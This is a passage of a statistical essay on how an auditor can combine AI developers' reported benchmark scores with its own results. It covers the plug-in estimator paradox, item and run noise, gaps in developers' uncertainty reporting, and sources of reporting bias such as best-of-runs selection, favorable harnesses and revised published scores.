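| 198 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 242 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 459 |
| 1,600 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 769 |

In the first row, an auditor that ran 400 tasks under two protocols gets only the precision of 137 tasks under one protocol. By 1,600 tasks, the two estimators are nearly the same. Once ρ is large, the gap between their variances shrinks roughly with the square of ρ, so a method designed for census data could ignore it.

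An auditor who finds a high correlation is right to conclude that the reported score is useful, but plugging the score in loses more precision when the correlation is high. At m = 100, the plug-in standard error is 2.9 points if the correlation is one third and 4.6 points if it is 0.9.

The extreme case is a developer that reports the target itself. X and Y are then the same, the slope is 1, and the plug-in estimate is Ȳ − (Ȳ − β̃), which is just β̃. The auditor has thrown away its own 400 results and adopted the developer's number. Nobody would be surprised that this loses precision when the developer ran only 100 tasks. (It also leaves nothing of the audit.)

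For any target and any reported score, Hu and colleagues give the plug-in variance, multiplied by n, as

E(φφ′) + A{Σ₁/ρ − E(ηη′)}A′, where A = E(φη′){E(ηη′)}⁻¹

Plugging in a single reported score that is correlated with the target makes the estimate less precise whenever that score has a larger standard error than the auditor's own estimate of β. Comparing these standard errors is a better test than comparing m with n, because the variance per observation may differ between the auditor's and developer's results.

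An auditor may not notice the loss of precision. If it also treats the reported score as exact when calculating its standard error, it will report 1.5 points regardless of the size of the developer's test, which would be correct if β were known. In the worked case, its nominal 95% intervals would then cover the true value about 51% of the time with 100 developer tasks, 76% with 400 and 90% with 1,600.

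### The weight is the problem

With m = 100, an estimator that puts weight ξ on the discrepancy has a variance, in squared points, of

6.25 − 10ξ + 31.25ξ²

This is a parabola. It starts at the auditor's own variance of 6.25, falls to its minimum at ξ = 0.16, and returns to 6.25 at ξ = 0.32. Any weight between 0 and 0.32 improves on the auditor's own result, but the plug-in weight is 0.8, which makes the result worse.

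The break-even weight is always twice the best weight. Here the best weight is 0.8ρ/(1 + ρ), so the plug-in weight of 0.8 exceeds the break-even weight exactly when ρ is below 1.

Outside information can't make an estimate worse if the auditor uses it well, despite what the name "paradox" suggests, because the auditor can always give it a weight of zero. Dai and colleagues measure the usefulness of outside information separately from any method of using it, and on their measure a reported score from 100 tasks has a small positive value. The plug-in estimator loses precision because it weights the reported score as if the developer had run an unlimited number of tasks.

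The remedy can be put in two steps. The auditor already has an estimate of β, from running the developer's protocol on its own 400 tasks, and the plug-in estimator replaces this with the reported score. Instead, the auditor should first average the two estimates of β in proportion to their precision, and then plug in the average. If the developer ran 100 tasks, the average is

(400 × 48 + 100 × 51)/500 = 48.6%

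which is 0.6 points above the auditor's own figure. The corrected estimate is 50.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 51.0%. If the developer ran 1,600 tasks, the average is 50.4% and the estimate is 50.5 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 52.4%. These are the efficient pooled estimates from before. The reported score now acts as a soft constraint, pulling the estimate of β towards itself more strongly the larger the developer's test was.

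### From a warning to a general remedy

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized integration model for improved statistical inference by leveraging external summary data*, introduced a method that accounts for the uncertainty in outside summaries. They proved that in large samples it is more precise than either the main data alone or the constrained estimator, and applied it to cervical cancer risk with data from a large screening program. According to Hu and colleagues, Zhang and Deng's team also warned that the constrained estimator could do worse than the main data alone.

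Even after the warning, a method that Zhai and Han published in 2022 for handling biased summaries ignored the summaries' uncertainty, as Hu and colleagues point out. Zhai and Han revised the method in 2024.

The remedy from Zhang and colleagues requires a parametric model, which has a limited number of unknowns. It reaches the efficiency bound for that model if it weights each summary correctly. Hu and colleagues extended the remedy to targets that don't require a parametric model, such as a plain pass rate or an average treatment effect.

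### A simulated treatment study

Hu and colleagues also tested the plug-in estimator in their first simulation, whose results for the efficient estimator appeared earlier. One background characteristic affects both a simulated patient's chance of receiving the treatment and their outcome, and the benefit of treatment grows with the square of that characteristic. The outside study fits a linear regression of the outcome on the characteristic and the treatment, omitting the squared term. Its coefficients are correlated with the average treatment effect that the main study aims to estimate, but don't equal it.

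The table shows each method's root mean squared error, multiplied by 100. The last column is for an estimator that uses the true β, which a real researcher wouldn't know.

| Main study | Outside study | Main study alone | Plug-in | Efficient pooling | β known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 12.51 | 19.09 | 10.90 | 3.54 |
| 500 | 500 | 13.06 | 12.32 | 9.53 | 3.57 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.11 | 9.48 | 8.22 | 3.54 |
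| 500 | 2,000 | 12.94 | 6.65 | 6.40 | 3.37 |
| 200 | 200 | 21.33 | 18.97 | 15.37 | 6.14 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 19.75 | 8.67 | 8.69 | 6.10 |

With 500 patients in the main study and 200 outside, plugging in the outside coefficients raised the typical error by about half. The variance formula predicts this closely from the other columns: 12.51² + 1.5 × (12.51² − 3.54²) is 372, whose square root is 19.3. The loss was large because the outside coefficients were so relevant. Using their exact values would have removed 92% of the variance, as much as a single score with a correlation of 0.96 would remove.

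In theory, plugging in should make no difference when the two studies are the same size, but the plug-in errors in the table are somewhat lower than those of the main study alone. Some of that difference is probably simulation noise, since the main study's error varies between 12.51 and 13.11 in the first four rows even though the outside study can't affect it. The two methods' average estimated standard errors were almost identical, at 12.88 and 12.86 for two studies of 500.

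The plug-in estimator's 95% intervals were wider than necessary, but they covered the true effect between 94.2% and 96.4% of the time because Hu and colleagues calculated the estimator's standard error correctly.

### The *Helicobacter pylori* trial

The paradox also appeared in the real trial described earlier, which compared the standard three-drug treatment for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach infection, with the same drugs plus traditional Chinese medicine. Of the trial's 362 patients, 180 received the standard treatment alone, as did all 110 patients at the outside hospital.

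| Method | Estimated benefit | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 0.0543 | 0.0442 | 0.110 |
| Plug-in | 0.0773 | 0.0520 | 0.068 |
| Efficient pooling | 0.0628 | 0.0394 | 0.055 |

The published numbers show that the plug-in estimator went wrong in the average for the standard treatment. The benefit is the average result on the combined treatment minus that average, so any error in it shifts the benefit by the same amount in the opposite direction. The outside average was about 2.3 points lower than the trial's own estimate, and plugging it in raised the estimated benefit from 5.4 to 7.7 points. In effect, the plug-in estimator discards the trial's 180 patients on standard treatment and uses the outside hospital's 110 instead.

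Efficient pooling raised the estimate by only 0.85 points, or 37% of the difference. That is close to the outside hospital's share of the patients on standard treatment (110 of 290, or 38%), so the efficient estimator was in effect averaging over all 290.

The plug-in estimator had a higher standard error than the trial alone, and its p-value was lower only because its estimate was further from zero. A researcher testing at the 10% level would have found a significant benefit with the plug-in estimator but not with the trial alone, and might have wrongly concluded that the outside data had made the estimate more precise. An auditor testing whether a model exceeds some capability threshold could make the same mistake, so it should compare correctly calculated standard errors before and after pooling.

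### What the remedy requires

The efficient estimator still requires transportability. Without it, weighting correctly for sampling noise does not remove bias. The derivation also assumes that the developer's sampling error is independent of the auditor's, which is not true if both ran the same tasks.

The auditor also has to estimate the slope from its own results, and noise in that estimate adds a little error. If the two protocols were unrelated, using the estimated slope in the worked case would raise the variance by less than about 0.25%.

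A more serious requirement is that the auditor know the variance of the reported score. Hu and colleagues show that an auditor who guesses this variance will still converge on the right answer as both tests grow, but may lose precision. With a single reported score, pooling can't do worse than the auditor's own result if the guess is at least half the true variance. Guessing too high only gives up some of the gain. Treating the score as exact means guessing a variance of zero, which is below that threshold.

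The margin can disappear with several scores. Suppose a developer publishes three scores from the same set of tasks, each with a correct standard error, and the auditor treats their errors as independent. If the tasks happened to be easy, all three scores will be too high, so their errors won't average out as the auditor expects. Hu and colleagues show that ignoring such correlations can't bring the paradox back with one or two scores, but they give an example with three in which it can, if the developer's test is small enough compared with the auditor's. To rule this out, the auditor needs the covariances between the scores as well as their standard errors.

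## How uncertain is a reported score, and what changes when both sides run the same questions?

Developers often don't report the variance that the efficient pooled estimator needs, so the auditor has to guess it. Both sides also usually run the same questions on a public benchmark, although the theory assumes separate ones. A second run of the same 198 questions might therefore reduce the standard error from 2.8 points to only 2.5, rather than the 2.0 expected with separate questions.

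### Items, runs and protocols

A score can be off because the test happened to contain easy or hard items, because the model was lucky or unlucky on those items, or because of the protocol.

Miller separates the first two errors. The model has some chance x of passing each item. The item variance is the variance of x across items, and the run variance is the average of x(1 − x), which comes from luck on each attempt. If the developer runs m items K times each and averages the results, the variance of its score is

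(item variance + run variance/K)/m

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts on many benchmarks. For a model with overall pass rate p, a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p described the spread of x well. Under that distribution, the item variance and the run variance are both p(1 − p)/2. At a pass rate of 80%, each is 0.08, so one run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.16/198), or 2.8 points. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at around 2–3%.

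If the two variances are equal, two single runs under the same protocol correlate at 0.08/0.16, or one half. That is higher than the one third in Miller's example but well below the 0.8 in the worked case. To reach 0.8, each side would need to average four runs per item.

Making the model less random doesn't necessarily make its score less uncertain. Miller gives a true/false version of that example. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of passing each item becomes either 0 or 1. The run variance disappears, but the item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from items at 0.2 and from runs at 0.8.

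Testing more independently drawn items always reduces the item error, but it reduces the run error only if luck on one item is unrelated to luck on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the sources of run-to-run variation, and these can affect many items at once. For example, when Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, some returned error messages instead of answers, and Epoch AI counted these as failures. An overloaded server can lower the score of a whole run this way, however many items the run contains.

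Error from differences in protocol may not shrink as the number of items grows. Suppose these differences typically move a score by 2 points. The standard error, including them, would be 3.5 points with 198 items and 2.2 with 1,600, and it would never fall below 2. For any one report the difference is fixed, so it acts as a bias and belongs in h.

It can be hard to tell protocol error from luck. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. That much variation between runs is plausible, since a run variance of 0.08 gives single runs a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the best and worst of five would differ by 4.7 points on average. However, the comparison could easily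 have missed a real prompt effect of 3 or 4 points.

### What developers report

There appears to be no full count of how often developers state standard errors, but the partial evidence is not encouraging. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires at least a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, plus the number of runs for full credit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with this standard. The reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 all included a version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals.

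Error bars seem to have become more common since then, but they can be hard to interpret. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that AI companies' error bars almost always show one standard error either way, often without a clear label. Anthropic described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which could mean either standard errors or confidence intervals. The only clearly labelled 95% intervals Arawjo found were METR's.

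Developers sometimes state the number of runs, but it varies between reports. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, Google averaged Gemini 3's score on SWE-bench Verified over 10 trials, while Anthropic has switched between 5 and 10 trials on GPQA. On AIME, a mathematics test, OpenAI went from 64 attempts per question for o1 to 8 for o3. OpenAI scored the model's most common answer to each question, so the change may have affected β as well as the noise.

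The number of items is easier to find because most benchmarks have a fixed size, but developers don't always run every item. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure difficulties.

Protocol settings are the worst documented. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results in a database and checked them for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as temperature and maximum output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and a third party, the developers' entries had none of these settings and the third parties' entries had 16.6% of them. Some developers may have stated the settings somewhere the database didn't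 capture, but an auditor would have to look for them.

Smaller developers are no more forthcoming. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the documentation of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In its main sample, 73% of models had documentation that gave evaluation results, but only 1.5% had results for more than one training run. Variation between training runs matters to someone who retrains the model from the same recipe, but an auditor testing the released model can ignore it.

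### When the standard error is missing

With one reported score, a guessed variance is safe if it is at least half the true one, as Hu and colleagues show. To see why, let Ω be the guess for Σ₁. The auditor then gives the discrepancy a weight of

E(φη)/{Ω/ρ + E(η²)}

Pooling does harm only when this weight is more than twice the best weight. For that to happen, the expression in braces must be less than half of its correct value, Σ₁/ρ + E(η²), which is impossible if Ω is at least half of Σ₁.

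The table shows what happens in the worked case with a report from 100 tasks. The auditor's own standard error is 2.5 points.

| Guessed variance ÷ true variance | Weight on the discrepancy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.80 | 4.3 |
| 1/4 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

An auditor that guesses a variance four times too high loses about half of the already small gain from pooling, while a guess four times too low makes pooling worse than ignoring the report. A low guess also makes the auditor overconfident. If it guesses half the true variance, pooling still improves the estimate, but the auditor would calculate a standard error of 2.2 points when the real one is 2.4, and its 95% intervals would contain the true value about 93% of the time.

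For a pass/fail score s on m independent items, s(1 − s)/m is a sensible estimate of the score's variance. It assumes a single run, so it is too high if the developer averaged several. If differences between items and between runs contribute equally to the single-run variance, the estimate is at most twice the true value. A more cautious auditor can use 0.25/m, because the variance per item can't exceed 0.25 when scores lie between 0 and 1.

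Several easy mistakes would put the guess below half:

- **Misreading an error bar.** If the auditor takes a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval, it will divide by 1.96 and end up with about a quarter of the true variance. The opposite mistake makes the variance nearly four times too high, which costs little, so the auditor should treat an unlabelled bar as one standard error.
- **Counting only run noise.** Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, for intervals that leave out item noise. With five runs and equal item and run variances, such an interval reflects only 0.016 of a true 0.096, or a sixth.
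- **Ignoring groups of related items.** DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the simple formula gives about a ninth of the true variance. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it gives a little over a quarter.
- **Using the formula on very small tests.** A model that passes all 30 of 30 items has s(1 − s)/m = 0, which makes the efficient pooled estimator identical to the plug-in. If the auditor starts from the assumption that all pass rates are equally likely, the standard error is about 3 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual methods are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred items.

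None of these mistakes reduces precision if the reported score is at least as precise as the auditor's own estimate of β, because even the plug-in estimator is safe in that case.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs of each, avoids omitting item noise by publishing two intervals. The headline interval reflects variation between tasks. The other reflects variation between runs, for comparison with benchmarks that report only that. This second interval is unreliable because it comes from just five run averages. If run scores are roughly normal, a variance estimated from five of them is less than half the true run variance about 26% of the time. Wang shows that item-level results give a far steadier estimate from the same runs.

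### Guessing for several scores

With three or more reported scores, correct variances aren't enough if the auditor ignores the correlations between the errors. In Hu and colleagues' example, the true matrix Σ₁ and the auditor's guess Ω are

| True Σ₁ | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Score 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

| Guess Ω | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
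|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The auditor's assumed variance must now be at least half the true variance for every weighted sum of the scores. For the plain sum, the auditor assumes a variance of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The true variance is the sum of all nine entries in Σ₁, which is 11, so the assumed variance is too small. In matrix terms, 2Ω − Σ₁ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 ± √2. Because 1 − √2 is negative, pooling can do harm when the developer's test is small enough.

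Two scores can't cause this problem, because the variance of a sum of two errors is at most twice the total of their separate variances. For k scores, the limit is k times the total. An auditor that knows the separate variances but not the correlations can therefore multiply each variance by k/2 to guarantee that it won't lose precision.

Treating correlated scores as independent does little harm with three scores, but the harm grows with the number of scores. Suppose the developer reports the model's pass rate on the same 100 tasks at several computing budgets, and these scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.8 with the auditor's target. If the auditor treats three such scores as independent, the standard error is 2.52 points, barely above the 2.50 from its own results alone. With ten scores, it rises to 3.3. Multiplying each of the ten variances by five lowers the standard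 error to 2.4, close to the 2.3 that the auditor could reach if it knew the correlations.

### When both sides run the same questions

So far, the developer and the auditor have used separate items. If both run GPQA Diamond, however, an unusually easy set of items raises both scores. Averaging the scores reduces the run error but not the item error.

If the item and run variances are both 0.08, the average of one run by the auditor and one by the developer on the same 198 questions has a variance of (0.08 + 0.08/2)/198, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. An auditor that assumed the two scores were independent would use (0.16/2)/198 and get 2.0 points. Its 95% intervals would then contain the true score only 89% of the time.

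| Runs in the average | True standard error (points) | If the runs had used separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 0 |

That is the favorable case, in which the developer reports the target itself. If the developer's protocol differs from the auditor's, a score on the same questions doesn't help at all. Pooling in the worked case uses the discrepancy to detect whether the auditor drew a hard set of tasks. If the developer ran the same tasks, their difficulty affects both scores and cancels out of the discrepancy. Only run noise from the two tests remains, and the best weight is zero because that noise is unrelated to the error in the auditor's own result.

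An auditor that overlooked this would add noise while believing it had gained precision. Suppose both sides run the same 400 tasks in the worked case. The theory for separate tasks gives a weight of 0.40 and a standard error of 2.1 points. With that weight, the true standard error would be at least 2.5 points, and as high as 2.6 if the run variance is 0.05, the maximum possible with a correlation of 0.8. All the gains calculated earlier for a developer with a different protocol therefore depend on the developer having tested different tasks from the pool than the auditor did.

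### When the questions are the target

Item error doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to know how the model does on the benchmark's own questions, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. The standard error for one run of GPQA Diamond is then √(0.08/198), or 2.0 points. The remaining error is independent between the auditor's run and the developer's, so averaging the two scores reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, which matches the ordinary formula.

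Wang considers this target appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important unsolved problems. An auditor also has reason to choose this narrower target when checking a developer's claim about a named benchmark. In that case, the auditor should compare the two scores rather than average them, because the average would include the claim being tested.

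### When the auditor runs part of the developer's test

An auditor that can't run a whole benchmark may run a random subset of it. Suppose the developer reports its average over m items, and the auditor runs n of them under both protocols. Suppose X is also reproducible, so rerunning the developer's protocol gives the same result on each item.

The plug-in estimator is now Ȳₙ − ζ(X̄ₙ − X̄ₘ), where X̄ₘ is the reported score and the subscripts give the number of items in each average. To find its variance, split each result under the auditor's protocol into a part predicted by X and a remainder e that is uncorrelated with X:

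Y = τ + ζ(X − β) + e

Substituting this into the estimator and subtracting τ leaves

error = ēₙ + ζ(X̄ₘ − β)

If r is the correlation between X and Y, the first term has a variance of (1 − r²)var(Y)/n and the second r²var(Y)/m. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add:

variance = {var(Y)/n} × {1 − r²(1 − n/m)}

A subset can't be larger than the whole, so n/m is at most 1 and the last factor can't exceed 1. The plug-in estimator therefore can't lose precision here. Its formula is the same as for separate samples, but there m could be smaller than n, which caused the loss. The plug-in weight is also the best weight here, so the auditor has no reason to reduce it.

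For example, if the pass rate is near one half, an auditor that runs 100 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 5.0 points using only its own results. If those results have a correlation of 0.8 with the developer's, adding the developer's score on all 500 problems reduces the standard error to 5.0 × √(1 − 0.64 × 0.8), or 3.5 points. If the auditor cares only about those 500 problems, and its own results are reproducible too, adding the developer's score reduces the standard error from 4.5 points to 2.7.

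The subset has to be random. An auditor that ran the 100 cheapest problems would probably get an easier set, and the correction would remove only the part of that bias that X predicts.

The guarantee fails if X is not reproducible, because the auditor's and the developer's runs then both add run noise to the discrepancy. If the item and run variances are equal, the plug-in estimator loses precision whenever the subset is more than half of the developer's test. For example, with a subset of 400 of the 500 items, a pass rate near one half, and each item equally hard under both protocols, it would raise the standard error from 2.5 points to 2.7. The auditor could prevent this loss by using a smaller weight that allows for the run noise, but the gain would be negligible.

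### Shared questions make discrepancies easier to detect

Shared questions are poor for pooling but good for checking a developer's score, because the error from the choice of questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If both sides run GPQA Diamond once, the discrepancy has a standard error of √(2 × 0.08/198), or 2.8 points. With two separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.16/198), or 4.0 points. To be significant at the 5% level, a discrepancy would have to exceed 5.6 points on shared questions and 7.9 on separate ones.

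Repeated runs increase the advantage of shared questions, because averaging reduces run-to-run noise, the only noise left when both sides answer the same questions. Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually average GPQA Diamond over 8 to 32 runs. With eight runs on each side, the threshold falls to 2.0 points on shared questions but only to 5.9 on separate ones. Wang gives similar figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A difference must be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, 8 if it accounts for this, and 2 to 4 if it also averages out the run noise.

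Comparing two different models this way requires item-level results or the correlation between the two models' results, because some questions are harder for one model than for the other. An auditor checking a developer's score on the same model needs neither, because the item errors cancel exactly if both sides really used the same protocol. In that case, the auditor can estimate the run variance by repeating its own test, and it needs only the reported score and the number of runs behind it from the developer.

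## How far do developers' scores differ from independent ones, and why?

In the worked case with 1,600 developer tasks, the efficient pooled estimator gives the discrepancy a weight of 0.64, so 64% of any reporting bias carries over into the auditor's estimate. Pooling lowers the variance from 6.25 to 3.05 squared points, and it no longer helps once the square of that carried-over bias exceeds the difference, which happens at a reporting bias of about 2.8 points. The average gap between developers' scores and independent ones was about 1 point for seven models on GPQA Diamond, which is below that limit, and 5 points for 194 pairs of scores on a wider range of benchmarks, which is above it. Individual gaps can be much larger. In September 2026, one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, depending on the software that ran it.

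The gap between a developer's score and an independent one equals the reporting bias only if the independent tester measured β correctly and chance did not contribute to the gap. The table lists five ways a developer's score can come out too high.

| Cause | Does rerunning the same items reveal it? | Does it shrink on larger tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several runs or models | Yes | Yes |
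| Using a favorable protocol | Yes, unless the auditor uses it too | No |
| Training on the test items | No | No |
| Leaving out unfavorable results | Partly | Partly |
| Testing a different model version | Yes | No |

A favorable protocol creates a reporting bias only if the developer doesn't disclose it, since the auditor could otherwise run the same one.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer runs a test several times and publishes the highest score. At a pass rate of 80%, single runs of GPQA Diamond have a run-to-run standard error of about 2 points. If the luck in each run is independent and roughly normal, the chance that all k runs fall below some level z is Φ(z)ᵏ, where z counts standard errors from the truth and Φ(z) is the chance that one run falls below z. The highest run is then, on average,

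k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

standard errors too high, where φ is the bell curve. This comes to 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten, or 2.3 and 3.1 points.

| Runs | Average excess of the best run | Standard deviation of the best run | Typical error of the best run | Typical error of the average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
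| 10 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The typical (root mean squared) error here leaves out the error from the choice of questions, which is the same in every row.

The best score from five runs varies less than the score from a single run. If a developer repeated the whole exercise, its best-of-five scores would differ by only about 1.3 points, so the result would look reproducible despite being 2.3 points too high.

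Selecting the best run breaks both assumptions behind pooling. The best of five runs is on average 2.3 points above β, and its distribution is slightly skewed, with a spread that the usual formula doesn't give. An auditor who knows the developer did five runs, but assumes it reported their average, would calculate a run-to-run standard error of 0.9 points for a score that is typically off by 2.7 points.

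Transportability fails because the auditor runs the protocol once on each task and so estimates the average result of a single run, while the developer's score estimates the average result of the best of five runs. This makes h equal to 2.3 points. An auditor who knew the number of runs could subtract the excess or select its own best run in the same way, but developers who report their best run have little reason to publish how many they did.

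This bias shrinks as the test grows because it is a multiple of the run-to-run standard error. With 1,600 items, that error is 0.7 points and the best of five runs is 0.8 points too high.

Selection can inflate published scores even when a developer is only checking for errors, not picking the highest number. Suppose a developer accepts any score at or above the true value, but suspects a mistake in any lower score and replaces it with the result of one fresh run. Half the time the first score stands, and those scores average 1.6 points too high. The other half of the time a fresh run replaces it, and those scores are right on average. Overall, the published scores average 0.8 points too high.

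### The best of several models

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. The best version's lead is then partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true pass rates of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and random variation between runs adds noise with the same standard deviation. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the highest averages 1.54 × 2.8 = 4.4 points above the group's mean. Half of the variance is noise, so half of that lead is too, and the published score is on average 2.2 points above that version's true pass rate.

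The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private models there before a release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the advantage of reporting only the best of several scores by drawing models from a family with an average score of 1200 and recording the highest. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 models but about 50 from 20, and these results are hard to reconcile. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the effect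 fades to zero as new votes come in.

The two sides seem to be measuring different things. For the best of 10 models to gain 100 points, the models' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, and for the best of 20 to gain 50, they would need one of 27. But after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, luck should move a score by only about 6 points on the usual Elo scale. Most of the simulated gain would therefore come from real differences between models, and that gain isn't a bias if the company releases the winner. From luck alone, the best of 50 would gain about 14 points, which is close to the operators' 11. An 11-point gain raises a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

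Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the difference is within the expected noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because selection bias comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. With intervals of roughly ±21 points, publishing the better score of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

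LMArena's operators first responded that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that a company could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. LMArena has since proposed that if a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score should be marked provisional until the model has collected 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes are a good remedy because the company didn't use them to choose which model to release. Scores that developers measure and publish themselves have no such correction.

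Searching for a good prompt also inflates a developer's score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic search methods to generate prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

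Those figures overstate the bias because they include the winner's real advantage over the other prompts. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal, with a prompt that scores 10 points higher getting only about 11% more weight. A fairer comparison is with another of the paper's methods, which repeatedly picks the best prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The winner's reported score exceeded that result by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations, so luck probably added a little under 1 point.

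### A favorable protocol

The choice of protocol can matter far more than luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules for itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark ran the model with two harnesses (another name for scaffolds). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

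| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI published the 99.9% score.

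Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares all models through one minimal interface, while the adapter measures what Astra can do with its maker's own tools. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any customer can use those tools, so an auditor who wants to know what customers could build might choose the adapter. But an auditor who ran the standard harness and assumed that OpenAI had done the same would face a reporting bias of 37 points.

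Readers could make a similar mistake with OpenAI's own table, which lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. TNW reports that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

The table also contains a small example of selection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores that are "the maximum at any effort", and the adapter's best score came at high effort rather than max. The six adapter scores average 98.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If effort made no difference, the best of six would average about 1.3 points above the mean. The actual best was 1.6 points above it, so chance alone could explain why high effort scored highest.

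### Scores that change after publication

OpenAI also changed several of its published scores around Astra's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement:

- Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. The draft figure matches the adapter's result at max effort.
- Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2%, and then back to 4.2%.
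- On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent software vulnerabilities went from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later returned to 5.5%, with a footnote blaming the low figure on the benchmark's limit of 300 turns.

Some changes were unfavorable to Astra. Two Claude models' scores on a health benchmark rose by nearly 2 points. OpenAI told Forlini that the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run create noise "within a few percentage points" in most evaluations. It also said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates.

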